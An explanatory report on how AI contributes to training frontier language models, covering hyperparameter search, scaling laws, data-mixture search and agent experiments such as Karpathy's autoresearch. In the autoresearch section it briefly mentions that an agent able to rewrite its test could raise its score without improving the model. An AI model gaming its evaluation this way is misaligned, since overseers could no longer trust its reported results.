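# How much AI contributes to training frontier models, and how outsiders could estimate it

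## What is being automated when AI helps to train a model?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Its behaviour depends on billions of internal numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts automatically to improve the predictions. Developers choose nearly everything else, including which texts the model is trained on and in what proportions, how the network is laid out, how large each adjustment is, and the order of the training stages. Together, these choices are called the training recipe. A hyperparameter is a setting in the recipe that developers fix, rather than one the model learns from data. An example is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.

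Developers have long used search programs to choose training settings such as the learning rate. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable models of their day) now also use their own language models for parts of the work. Outsiders find it hard to tell how much of the recent progress this explains, partly because "AI helps to train AI" can mean a search over learning rates, a chatbot that repairs a broken script, or a model that writes training exercises for its successor. These contribute at different stages of making a model.

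### How a model comes about

The companies with the strongest models publish little about how they train them, so the clearest accounts come from more open developers. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented every stage of building a family of models at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, and released the data and code. The larger model in the family has 32 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, covers less of the process but describes a much bigger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

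Developers first prepare the training data by collecting web pages, scientific papers and program code, removing duplicates and junk, and deciding how much of each kind to keep. They count text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. Ettinger and colleagues started with 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and drew from it a mix of about 6 trillion, in which the better documents appear more than once. Developers typically also choose what to filter out. DeepSeek's filter removes mass-produced and templated web pages, because training on too much machine-written text can make models worse.

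In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in this mix. The recipe for this stage sets the architecture (the layout of the network), the optimiser (the rule that turns prediction errors into adjustments), the batch size (how many tokens the model processes between adjustments) and how the learning rate changes over time. DeepSeek held the learning rate of V4-Pro at 0.0002 for most of a run of 33 trillion tokens, then lowered it to a tenth of that. These settings change between releases. The company trained the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens, in batches that grew to 75.5 million. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its successor was trained on 45 trillion tokens, in constant batches of 100.6 million. Some choices are not based on theory. When the training of V4 became unstable, the engineers found two remedies that worked but acknowledged that they could not fully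 explain why.

Midtraining is a shorter phase that concentrates on skills the developers want to strengthen, and their main choice is the mixture of data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a final mixture of 45% coding, 30% science and mathematics, 15% general knowledge and 10% text carried over from pretraining. The developers included the pretraining text so that the model would not lose what it already knew.

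Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. The developers choose the examples, the problems, the scoring rule and the length of each stage, with little theory to guide them. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge this, and for fine-tuning they tried four learning rates side by side, each on 256 graphics processors (GPUs) for 36 hours. After their first release, they continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and published the improved model as Olmo 3.1 Think.

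Throughout this process, developers test models on sets of problems called benchmarks. They use the results to choose which version of a model to keep, so the choice of tests is in effect part of the recipe. Small models do no better than chance on hard mathematics, so their scores don't distinguish a good recipe from a bad one. Ettinger and colleagues therefore measured how much probability small models gave to the correct answer, which changes well before the models can produce that answer themselves.

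### The small runs before the large one

Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs and cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That sum covers running a recipe that Ettinger and colleagues had already worked out on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Developers make most of their choices in such proxy runs, which are small, cheap training runs used to predict how a setting will affect a large one. Practitioners often call them ablations.

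Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) shows what this looks like day to day. The company, which hosts and builds open models, was developing SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Its baseline recipe was a plain text file that specified the training data (70% educational web pages, 20% Python code and 10% mathematics), a network of 16 layers, a peak learning rate of 0.0005, and a few dozen further lines of settings. To test an idea, the team changed one thing in the file, trained a 1-billion-parameter model for about a day and a half on eight GPUs, and compared the scores. It ran over 100 such experiments. The experiments, debugging and one forced restart used 161,280 GPU-hours in total, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

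The team had good reason to run tests rather than rely on reasoning alone. Adding scientific papers to the training data can make a small model worse, even though they look like ideal material. Small runs can also be misleading, because in Hugging Face's experience a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, although a change that hurts a small model is safe to discard.

Developers use the same procedure to choose data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tested four midtraining mixtures for an 8-billion-parameter model, using 10 billion tokens each. Only the mixture with extra code improved every benchmark, and the developers used it for the full 150 billion tokens. *ZGCM-1* (2026) also used trial runs to choose the mixture for supervised fine-tuning.

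Some parts of the training recipe may have little room left for improvement. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that open frontier models since 2025 with published recipes have converged on the same optimiser, Muon, with much the same settings. Developers may have found the best settings, or they may be copying each other, since new projects usually start from a predecessor's recipe (the makers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, began with the architecture of DeepSeek-V3). Either way, published optimiser settings are unlikely to reveal one laboratory's advantage over another.

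### Four kinds of automation

Researchers propose a change, run the trial, read the scores and choose what to try next, then repeat the loop. Software can take over any part of it.

The oldest form of automation is numerical search, in which a program receives a list of settings and a score and looks for the combination that scores best, without understanding what the settings mean. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reduces a recipe to three numbers (model size, pretraining tokens, and computing power used for reinforcement learning), fits curves to the results of actual runs, and uses a grid search, which tries every combination on a list, to find the best way to divide a fixed budget. The result holds only within the range of the runs used to fit the curves. Methods more efficient than grid search use the results so far to pick the next trial.

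An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a computing cluster. Given training code and a score to raise, it can rewrite the optimiser itself, whereas a numerical search can only vary the numbers someone has listed for it. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, distinguish improving a metric that people have defined, which agents can already do, from inventing a training method from start to finish, which is harder. When they gave two agents 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a method, neither came near the human-made method used for comparison.

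Much of the AI use inside a laboratory is more ordinary. Researchers have AI assistants write code, explain error messages or watch long runs overnight. The assistant may be the same model as the agent, but the researcher decides which experiment to run next. This help shortens the time between an idea and a result, whatever the idea is about, but doesn't include choosing hyperparameters.

AI can also be part of the training recipe itself. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes using various open models to prepare midtraining data by cleaning source texts, rewriting them in different styles, solving problems that lacked an answer key and checking the finished material. In reinforcement learning, a model can grade the answers of the model being trained. Synthetic data and AI graders are parts of a recipe, whereas numerical search, agents and assistants change how developers arrive at one,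 so only those three count as AI's contribution to the search for better recipes. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because an agent may design the pipeline that produces the synthetic data. In that case, the design is part of the search and the data is part of the recipe.

Few published figures reflect these distinctions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures the agents' running time in eight-hour days, and it combines experiment code, technical help and the monitoring of runs. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of "research output". That is a different and much stronger claim, because an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a day of effort but no output. Anthropic's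 best-known figure, that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, also covers many kinds of work. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that companies do not agree on what "self-improvement" means. Some count any feedback from AI into the next model, while others count only a fully autonomous process.

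*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, offers a finer breakdown. It divides the work of a frontier laboratory into more than sixty tasks in six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. Even this breakdown would not isolate recipe search, which runs through most of the phases. Testing a new data mixture, for example, involves deciding to test it, designing the trial, building the dataset, running the training and analysing the scores. Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by stage of training but decided against it, partly because writing code for experiments would appear at every stage.

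### What counts as a gain

A capability gain is an increase in what a model can do, which developers and outsiders in practice measure with benchmarks. A single benchmark is poorly suited to comparing models released years apart, because a test that is hard today is often too easy two years later. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses 41 benchmarks.

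The ECI borrows its method from school testing, where examiners must compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model receives a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI then assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

and finds the values that best fit all known results at once. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score climbs around that point. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so that going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Models that never took the same test become comparable through other models that took both.

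Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is some evidence that one number can stand for general ability. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores carry meaning. When the index came out, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. Developers can inflate their scores by training towards particular benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations, including any that might come from automated AI research. But because the index is calculated only from benchmark scores, it can show that models improved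 faster but not why.

Developers can make models more capable by using more compute (computing power) in training, by finding better methods or data, or by letting the finished model compute for longer when someone uses it. For example, Olmo 3 comes in a Think version that writes out long reasoning before it answers and an Instruct version that skips this for speed, both built on the same kind of base model. Algorithmic progress means achieving more with a given amount of training compute through better methods or data.

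Improvements in training method are usually measured by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the improvement. If a new recipe achieves with one month of computing what the old one achieved with three, the gain is 3. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 Think comes close to Qwen 3 32B, a Chinese model of the same size, after training on about a sixth of the tokens. For models of equal size, that means roughly a sixth of the pretraining compute, but the recipe's gain is less than 6. Olmo doesn't fully match Qwen, and the last trillions of tokens in a very long run usually add less than the first, so Qwen's developers might have come nearly as far with fewer.

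### Two questions

Two questions overlap only partly: how much AI helps with research and development as a whole, and how much of the improvement in models comes from automated search over training recipes. An assistant that halves the time researchers spend on debugging speeds up everything a laboratory does, including work on safety tests and on serving customers, without choosing any training settings. A grid search over learning rates is automated search, but counts of agent hours or AI-written code omit it because it involves no language model.

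Growth in compute makes it harder to tell how much AI helps researchers run more experiments and find better training recipes. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in 2026 as they adopted coding agents, but the company notes that its available compute also grew considerably. A laboratory with more processors would have run more experiments, and probably found better recipes, even with its earlier tools.

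## How do laboratories search for good training settings?

Numerical search compares training runs by a score, usually the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

### Random search and Bayesian optimisation

The simplest alternative to a grid is to draw settings at random. The developer chooses a range for each setting, the program tries random combinations from those ranges, and the developer keeps the best one. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that this usually works better than a grid. With nine trials over learning rate and batch size, a grid tests only three values of each setting, while random search tests nine. This helps because usually only a few settings matter much, and random search tries more values of those few. Random trials can also all run at once, because none depends on the result of another.

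Random search makes no use of its own results, however. Bayesian optimisation does, and *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012) applied it to the tuning of learning programs. After a few initial trials, the program repeats three steps:

1. It fits a statistical model, typically a Gaussian process, to all results so far. For any untried setting, this model gives a predicted loss μ and an uncertainty σ. The uncertainty is small close to past trials and large far away from them.
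2. It scores the untried settings with a rule called an acquisition function. A common choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best loss so far, counting a failure as zero.
3. It runs the trial with the highest score and adds the result to the data.

If L is the loss of the proposed trial, which the model treats as a random number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

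expected improvement = average of max(0, best loss so far − L)

Suppose the best loss so far is 2.50. The model predicts 2.49 for setting A, with little uncertainty (σ = 0.005). It predicts 2.52 for setting B, which is worse than the current best, but with much more uncertainty (σ = 0.05). The expected improvement is 0.0100 for A and 0.0115 for B, so the program tries B. Choosing settings this way leads the program to explore where predictions are uncertain, as well as to refine what already works. The extra calculation is worthwhile when each trial takes a lot of compute, as a training run does.

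### Stopping weak runs early

Researchers can often spot a poor setting long before a run ends. Successive halving, which Jamieson and Talwalkar popularised in 2016, saves compute by giving most candidates only a short trial. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through an example with 81 random candidates, where a full run takes 81 units of compute. The program trains all 81 for one unit each and keeps the best third. It trains those 27 for three units each, then 9 candidates for nine units each, 3 for twenty-seven each, and the last one in full. Each of the five rounds takes 81 units, so the whole search uses as much compute as five full runs.

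Successive halving may drop a setting in the first round because it starts slowly, even if it would finish well. *Hyperband* (2016) reduces this risk by running successive halving several times, varying how early it drops candidates. In the same example, the version that drops them earliest starts with 81 candidates at one unit each, while the version at the other extreme trains 5 candidates in full. Together, the five versions test 143 candidates using less compute than 25 full runs. Hyperband is at most a constant factor slower than random search, but it still draws its candidates at random. *DEHB* (2021) therefore combines Hyperband with an evolutionary search that learns from earlier candidates.

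Population-based training changes the settings during the run. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained a group of models side by side in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. At intervals, the program replaces a weak model's parameters and settings with those of a strong one, then slightly alters the copied settings. This produces a schedule instead of one fixed value. The learning rate, for example, can rise and fall over the run. Google and DeepMind developed a general version for large computing clusters, which Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019) used in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* to train WaveNet, a model that produces human-sounding speech.

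All of these methods need many trials, and at full size each trial is a complete training run. Twenty Bayesian trials run one after another, each as long as the main Olmo 3 run, would have taken three years and cost $55 million. Successive halving would have cost as much as five full runs, and a population of twenty models would have needed twenty times as many processors. These searches would cost more for frontier models, which are far larger than Olmo 3.

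Developers therefore run the search on small models. But the best settings change with size. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by researchers from Microsoft and OpenAI, shows that the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted roughly tenfold as the network grew from 256 units wide to 8,192. The narrow network's best rate gave very bad results on the widest network. Developers can either build the network so that the best settings stay the same, or measure how the settings change with size and extrapolate.

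### Settings that carry over from small models

Maximal update parametrisation, or muP, is a way of building a network so that the best training settings stay roughly constant as the network gets wider. Each unit adds up signals from the layer below, so a wider layer adds more terms to the sum. Before training, the terms are random and partly cancel out, so the sum grows only with the square root of the width. Training pushes many of the terms in the same direction, which makes the sum grow in proportion to the width. Without muP, a learning rate that moderately changes a narrow network's output can therefore make a wide network's output explode.

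Lowering the learning rate everywhere doesn't solve the problem. The word embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the input) change by the same amount at any width, so with a very low rate they hardly learn at all. muP instead gives each kind of layer its own rule. With Adam, a widely used optimiser, the hidden layers follow

hidden-layer learning rate = base rate × (proxy width / target width)

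while the rate for the embeddings stays fixed and the output layer starts from smaller random values. Each step then changes the signals in every layer by about the same amount, whatever the width. The developer builds the large model according to these rules, tunes a narrow version of it, and copies the settings across.

The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* was on the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A random search on a proxy model with about 40 million parameters, 168 times smaller, used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. With the settings it found, the large model reached a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a fresh run with GPT-3's original settings. Some of that gap may not come from tuning, because the fresh run mistakenly used a different method for tracking word positions and the tuned model trained with more precise arithmetic.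 The paper's translation tests give clearer evidence that copying settings from a small model works. Training broke down when the settings were copied without the muP rules, but settings copied with the rules matched or slightly beat the standard ones.

The theory covers transfer across width, but only experiments support transfer across depth, batch size and training time. Settings that guard against overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, did not transfer. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the rules and finds that the best settings need adjusting for longer training. This matters because the final run is usually much longer than the proxy runs.

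### Laws fitted to small runs

The other approach measures how the best settings change with model size, without redesigning the network. Developers tune models at several small sizes, plot the best values on logarithmic axes, and look for a straight line, which indicates a power law. They then extend the line to predict the best settings for the large run.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published laws of this kind in 2024, based on eight compute budgets from 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 operations. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey whose authors later added DeepSeek's work, gives them as

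best learning rate = 0.3118 × C^(−0.1250)

best batch size = 0.2920 × C^(0.3271)

where C is the training compute. Ten times more compute calls for a learning rate about a quarter lower and a batch slightly more than twice as large. DeepSeek checked the predictions on models with 7 and 67 billion parameters. A drawback is that the formulas give the same answer for a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on little, as long as the compute is equal.

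The Chinese company StepFun separated the two quantities. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 3,700 models from scratch, using nearly a million GPU-hours and about 100 trillion tokens. With N for the number of parameters (leaving out the embeddings) and D for the number of training tokens, their "Step Law" is

best learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

best batch size = 0.58 × D^(0.571)

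To test Step Law, StepFun held back the largest case, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and trained 120 versions of it with different settings. Step Law's settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the best version's, compared with 0.37% for the best earlier law and 0.93% for DeepSeek's formula. The comparison somewhat favours Step Law because StepFun's runs lowered the learning rate almost to zero at the end, whereas most earlier laws came from runs that stopped at a fixed fraction of the peak rate. This difference changes which peak rate is best.

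The 0.09% error is also an error in the loss, and it is weak evidence of how close the learning rate was to the best one. The loss is nearly flat around the best point, so settings can be noticeably off with little harm. This is one reason such simple formulas are useful.

Laws from different teams can disagree even on direction. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found

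best learning rate = 38.4588 × N^(−0.2219) × D^(−0.3509)

so more data calls for a lower rate, whereas Step Law calls for a higher one. The likely explanation is batch size. Zhou and colleagues fixed it at 4 million tokens, while in Step Law it grows with the data, and larger batches generally tolerate larger steps. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) supports this, showing that some rules for enlarging the batch do make the best learning rate rise with the amount of data. A developer who takes the learning rate from one law and the batch size from another may get a poor combination.

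Zhou and colleagues also compared their law with muP. They fitted the law on models of 0.55 to 3 billion parameters, then trained models of 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The law's settings gave better results than muP's at both sizes. After a final phase on high-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, against 42.2% with muP. The difference is small and comes from single large runs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer network designs already keep the layers in balance, so muP has less to correct.

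### How far the laws stretch

A power law is reliable only near the runs that produced it. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (Romanyukov, Novikov et al., 2026) tested Step Law on models of 0.25 to 2 million parameters, far below its original range. Across 815 runs, a power law still described the best settings, but Step Law's learning rates were typically four times too high. The runs also used different data and a smaller vocabulary than the original ones, so model size may not explain the whole difference.

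Developers usually need to extrapolate from small training runs to larger ones, but the straight-line trends bend at larger scales. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained models of 22 to 707 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens for *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026). At the larger scales, the best learning rate was higher than a straight line through the smaller runs predicted. They attribute the bend to the optimiser. The angle by which each step turns the model's weights depends on the size of the weights as well as the learning rate, and at low learning rates the weights take very long to settle to a stable size. When they fitted the law to the actual turn per step, which they call the effective learning rate, the line stayed much straighter.

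They also found it better to shorten the run than to shrink the model. Their proxy runs trained the full-size model on less data, using 13% of the target run's compute. A law for the effective learning rate, fitted to these runs, led to settings that needed only 1.2% more compute than the best ones to reach the same loss. A law for the ordinary learning rate, fitted to the same runs, led to settings that needed 17% more. That 17% corresponded to a difference in loss of only 0.0066, so errors that look negligible in the loss can require much more compute to make up.

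Some published laws rest on much less evidence. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) extends the idea to further training of an existing model, but its search covered only three learning rates and three batch sizes, at two model sizes. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes a more careful procedure, in which researchers tuned models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters and widened each search grid until the best value no longer lay on its edge. They then checked the resulting laws by training models with 4 and 10 billion parameters.

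### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens and can use about a tenth as much compute as the main run to find the learning rate. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or 7.7 × 10^21 in total. If a GPU performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the main run needs about 5,300 GPU-hours.

The developer trains proxy models of four sizes, trying five learning rates at each size. Each model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, like the large model. For the best rates, the table uses values calculated from Step Law in place of measured results.

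| Proxy size | Tokens | GPU-hours for five runs | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.5 billion | 6.5 | 0.0023 |
| 250 million | 5 billion | 26 | 0.0017 |
| 500 million | 10 billion | 104 | 0.0013 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 417 | 0.0010 |

The 20 runs take about 550 GPU-hours, and three quarters of that goes on the largest proxy. Each doubling in size multiplies the best rate by about 0.755, which corresponds to the law

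best learning rate = 4.49 × N^(−0.406)

The target is three doublings above the largest proxy, so the predicted learning rate is 0.0010 × 0.755³, or about 0.00043. Step Law's batch-size formula gives about 1.4 million tokens.

Now suppose the line bends upwards, as Yang and colleagues observed, and the best rate is really twice as high. Their measurements on the 707-million-parameter model allow a rough estimate of how much more compute training at half the best rate would need to reach the same loss. It is about 12% if their error figures use natural logarithms, or about 25% if they use base 2, the base of their learning-rate grid. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that is between 640 and 1,300 GPU-hours, more than the whole search used. Avoiding the error would be a compute-equivalent gain of 1.12 to 1.25. Too high a rate can be worse, because it can make training fail altogether.

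### Searching for the data mixture

The proportions of different text sources in the training data are also settings, and developers can search for good ones in the same way. They can test mixtures by hand when there are only a few candidates, but twenty sources allow far too many combinations for that.

Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used a small model to find the proportions during training. They first trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on an ordinary mixture. They then trained a second model of the same size, and kept increasing the share of whichever sources it predicted much worse than the reference model did. Comparing the two models avoids wasting extra training on text that is simply hard to predict. They averaged the proportions over the whole run and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which needed 2.6 times fewer steps to reach the accuracy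 of a model trained on the dataset's default mixture.

Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, trained 512 tiny models, each with a million parameters, on different random data mixtures. They then fitted a regression that predicts the loss from the mixture's proportions. They used it to score many untried mixtures and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the most promising one. That model did better than models trained on 64 other mixtures, and the search needed about a tenth of DoReMi's compute. Ettinger and colleagues used a version of this approach for Olmo 3, with a separate regression for each task.

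RegMix depends on small models ranking the mixtures in the same order as large ones, which they may not do. *AutoScale* (Kang et al., 2024) found that the best mixture changes with the amount of training data. *Data Mixing Laws* (Ye et al., 2024) accounts for this by combining a formula for the effect of the proportions with separate laws for model size and training length. With the resulting mixture, a 1-billion-parameter model performed as well as it would have with 48% more training steps on the default mixture.

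These gains are larger than those from correcting a learning rate, but they were measured against default mixtures that nobody had optimised in this way. A laboratory that already searches for its mixtures should expect smaller gains from searching again.

### What this means for attribution

None of these methods needs a language model to suggest settings. The proxy models are often language models, but the search only measures their loss. OpenAI researchers co-wrote the muP paper before ChatGPT existed, and DeepSeek was using fitted laws by 2024. So when a laboratory reports that software chose its training settings, outsiders can't tell from that whether AI is speeding up AI development.

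People still decide which settings to vary, which formula to fit and when to distrust an extrapolation. Agents can take over some of these decisions, and the fair test is how much they improve on what Bayesian optimisation or a fitted formula achieves with the same compute. An agent that only finds a better learning rate can do little for a laboratory that already tunes well. To make a large difference, it would have to improve parts of the training recipe that numerical search cannot optimise.

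## Can language-model agents find better training recipes?

Public tests show that the newest language-model agents improve small training runs modestly. But agents did poorly when researchers asked them to invent a new training method.

### The agent search loop

A researcher gives the agent a small training program, a time limit for each run and a score to improve. The agent then repeats six steps:

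1. It reads the training code and a log of earlier experiments.
2. It proposes a change, such as a larger batch or a new rule for updating the parameters.
3. It edits the code.
4. It runs a short training job.
5. It reads the score.
6. If the score improved, it keeps the edited code as the new starting point. If not, it goes back to the previous version. Either way, the result goes into the log.

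Bayesian optimisation chooses new settings using only past scores. An agent also draws on its training text, which includes a lot of writing about neural networks, and it can change the method as well as the settings.

An agent with this freedom can break the code. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, let several models rewrite a training program, and 87–94% of the attempts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, failed. The agent also uses paid computing time to think between runs, and people have to check what it claims to have found.

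The runs themselves can cost far more. At five minutes each, 700 runs take 58 GPU-hours, or about $120 at $2 per GPU-hour. Hugging Face's trial runs for SmolLM3 took about 288 GPU-hours each, so 700 of them would take about 200,000 GPU-hours, nearly three quarters as much as the model's main run. An agent can therefore try hundreds of ideas only when very short runs are informative.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

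The best-known example of the loop is autoresearch, a small public program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In the program's notes, Karpathy (2026) proposes giving an agent "a small but real LLM training setup" and letting it experiment overnight. The agent works on a simplified version of nanochat, his program for training small language models. Each run lasts five minutes on a single GPU, so the agent can complete about a hundred a night.

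The model has about 50 million parameters. Its score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits it needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on. A lower score is better. Counting per byte instead of per token keeps scores comparable when the agent changes how the model splits text into tokens.

Ferreira and colleagues reproduce a prompt for this agent. The agent may change anything in the main training file, including the architecture and the optimiser, but a second file is read-only. Such restrictions matter because an agent that could rewrite the test could improve its score without improving the model. The prompt also tells the agent to value simplicity, so a small gain from deleting code counts for more than a large gain from adding complexity.

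According to Ferreira and colleagues, Karpathy's agent reached a score of about 0.978 in fewer than 100 runs. VibeCodeHQ, a website about AI coding, gives the starting score as 0.9979, which would make the improvement about 2%. The site also reports, second-hand, that the agent kept 15 of 83 changes in one search and 29 of 276 in another, which used eight GPUs.

Fortune (2026) reports that in a longer, two-day search, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training time. Karpathy then applied the same changes to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11% faster.

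So the gain carried over to a larger model, which makes it more credible than a better score on the original model. It corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 1.11 or 1.12, depending on whether the 11% refers to speed or to time saved. In the worked example for the 8-billion-parameter model, correcting a learning rate set at half its best value gave a gain of 1.12 to 1.25, so two days of agent search achieved about as much as one such correction. Karpathy's test covered only one step up in size, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 30,000 times as many parameters as autoresearch's standard model.

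### Lucky scores and short runs

Two runs of the same code give slightly different scores, partly because each starts from different random numbers. A loop that keeps every change that raises the score will therefore sometimes keep a worthless one that raised it by chance.

It is possible to estimate how often this happens. Suppose that none of the agent's changes has any effect, so that all the differences between scores are luck. The first change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original score, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. After n changes,

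expected number kept = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1)

With luck alone, an agent would keep about 4 changes out of 83, 5 out of 276 and 6 out of 700. The autoresearch agent kept 15, 29 and about 20, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But a few of the changes it kept may do nothing, and the best score in the log probably overstates the improvement. Researchers can correct for the overstatement by running the final code several more times.

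The loop scores every experiment on the same validation text, so after hundreds of rounds the agent may have kept changes that suit that text better than text in general. Rerunning the code doesn't reveal this, but scoring the final model on fresh text would.

The time limit also affects which changes look good. A smaller network completes more training steps in five minutes, so it can beat a larger network that would win if both trained for an hour. The best learning rate also depends on the model's size and the length of the run, as the fitted laws show. Some of the improvements an agent finds will therefore disappear at larger scale, and only larger tests can identify them for sure. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) tries to train agents to use what they learn from low-compute experiments to configure ones that need too much compute for trial and error.

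### Agents against classical search

Ferreira and colleagues compared agents to classical search on the autoresearch task, testing nine methods with equal compute. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, split into five-minute runs, and they repeated every search three times. The classical methods could vary 14 settings, which a script extracted from Karpathy's code. The researchers set the range for each setting by hand.

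Among the classical methods, TPE is a form of Bayesian optimisation that estimates where good and bad settings lie. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, which it gradually moves towards those that scored well. The table gives the average best score, the spread between the three repeats, and the share of runs that crashed because they ran out of memory.

| Method | Best bits per byte | Out of memory |
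|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing the code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
| Starting recipe | about 0.991 | |

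Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even Opus 4.6, Anthropic's strongest model in the test, fell short of the best classical method. The gap was 0.0002, about a tenth of the spread between repeats, so I would call the result a tie. That is still disappointing for an agent that could change anything in the program, especially since the comparison left out the language model's inference time.

The classical methods had an advantage too, because Karpathy had already separated out the 14 settings in his script and people had chosen sensible ranges for them. An agent can start without that preparation. The agent in this test also had no tools for looking up papers or documentation.

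Language models did worst when they could only choose numbers. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized Chinese model, barely changed the starting recipe when adjusting the 14 settings. Two other methods used it to predict which settings would score well. In these methods, 48% and 61% of runs ran out of memory, about as many as with random search, even though the model saw the full history of earlier trials. TPE keeps a numerical record of where failures occur, and only 11% of its runs ran out of memory.

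The best method combined CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposed settings for every trial, and in 30% of trials the language model was given the proposal and the state of the search and could replace the proposal. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model had background knowledge that a numerical method lacks. It changed the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and chose a form of attention that uses less memory.

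With Opus 4.6, the hybrid's average score was about as good as the best of the three CMA-ES runs (0.9741). The language model seems to have helped partly by making bad runs less likely. However, it had to be limited to a minority of the trials. When Qwen3.5-27B handled 80% of them, the score worsened to 0.9902, close to that of the starting recipe.

*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) explains why language models can look better at choosing training settings than they are. Its tests tuned models for tabular data (rows and columns), not language models. The language model's apparent ability to find good settings in very few trials came from starting with a good default configuration. When classical search started from the same default, it caught up within a few trials and then overtook the language model. The language model's own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage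 points to the score used during the search and produced no measurable gain on data held back for testing.

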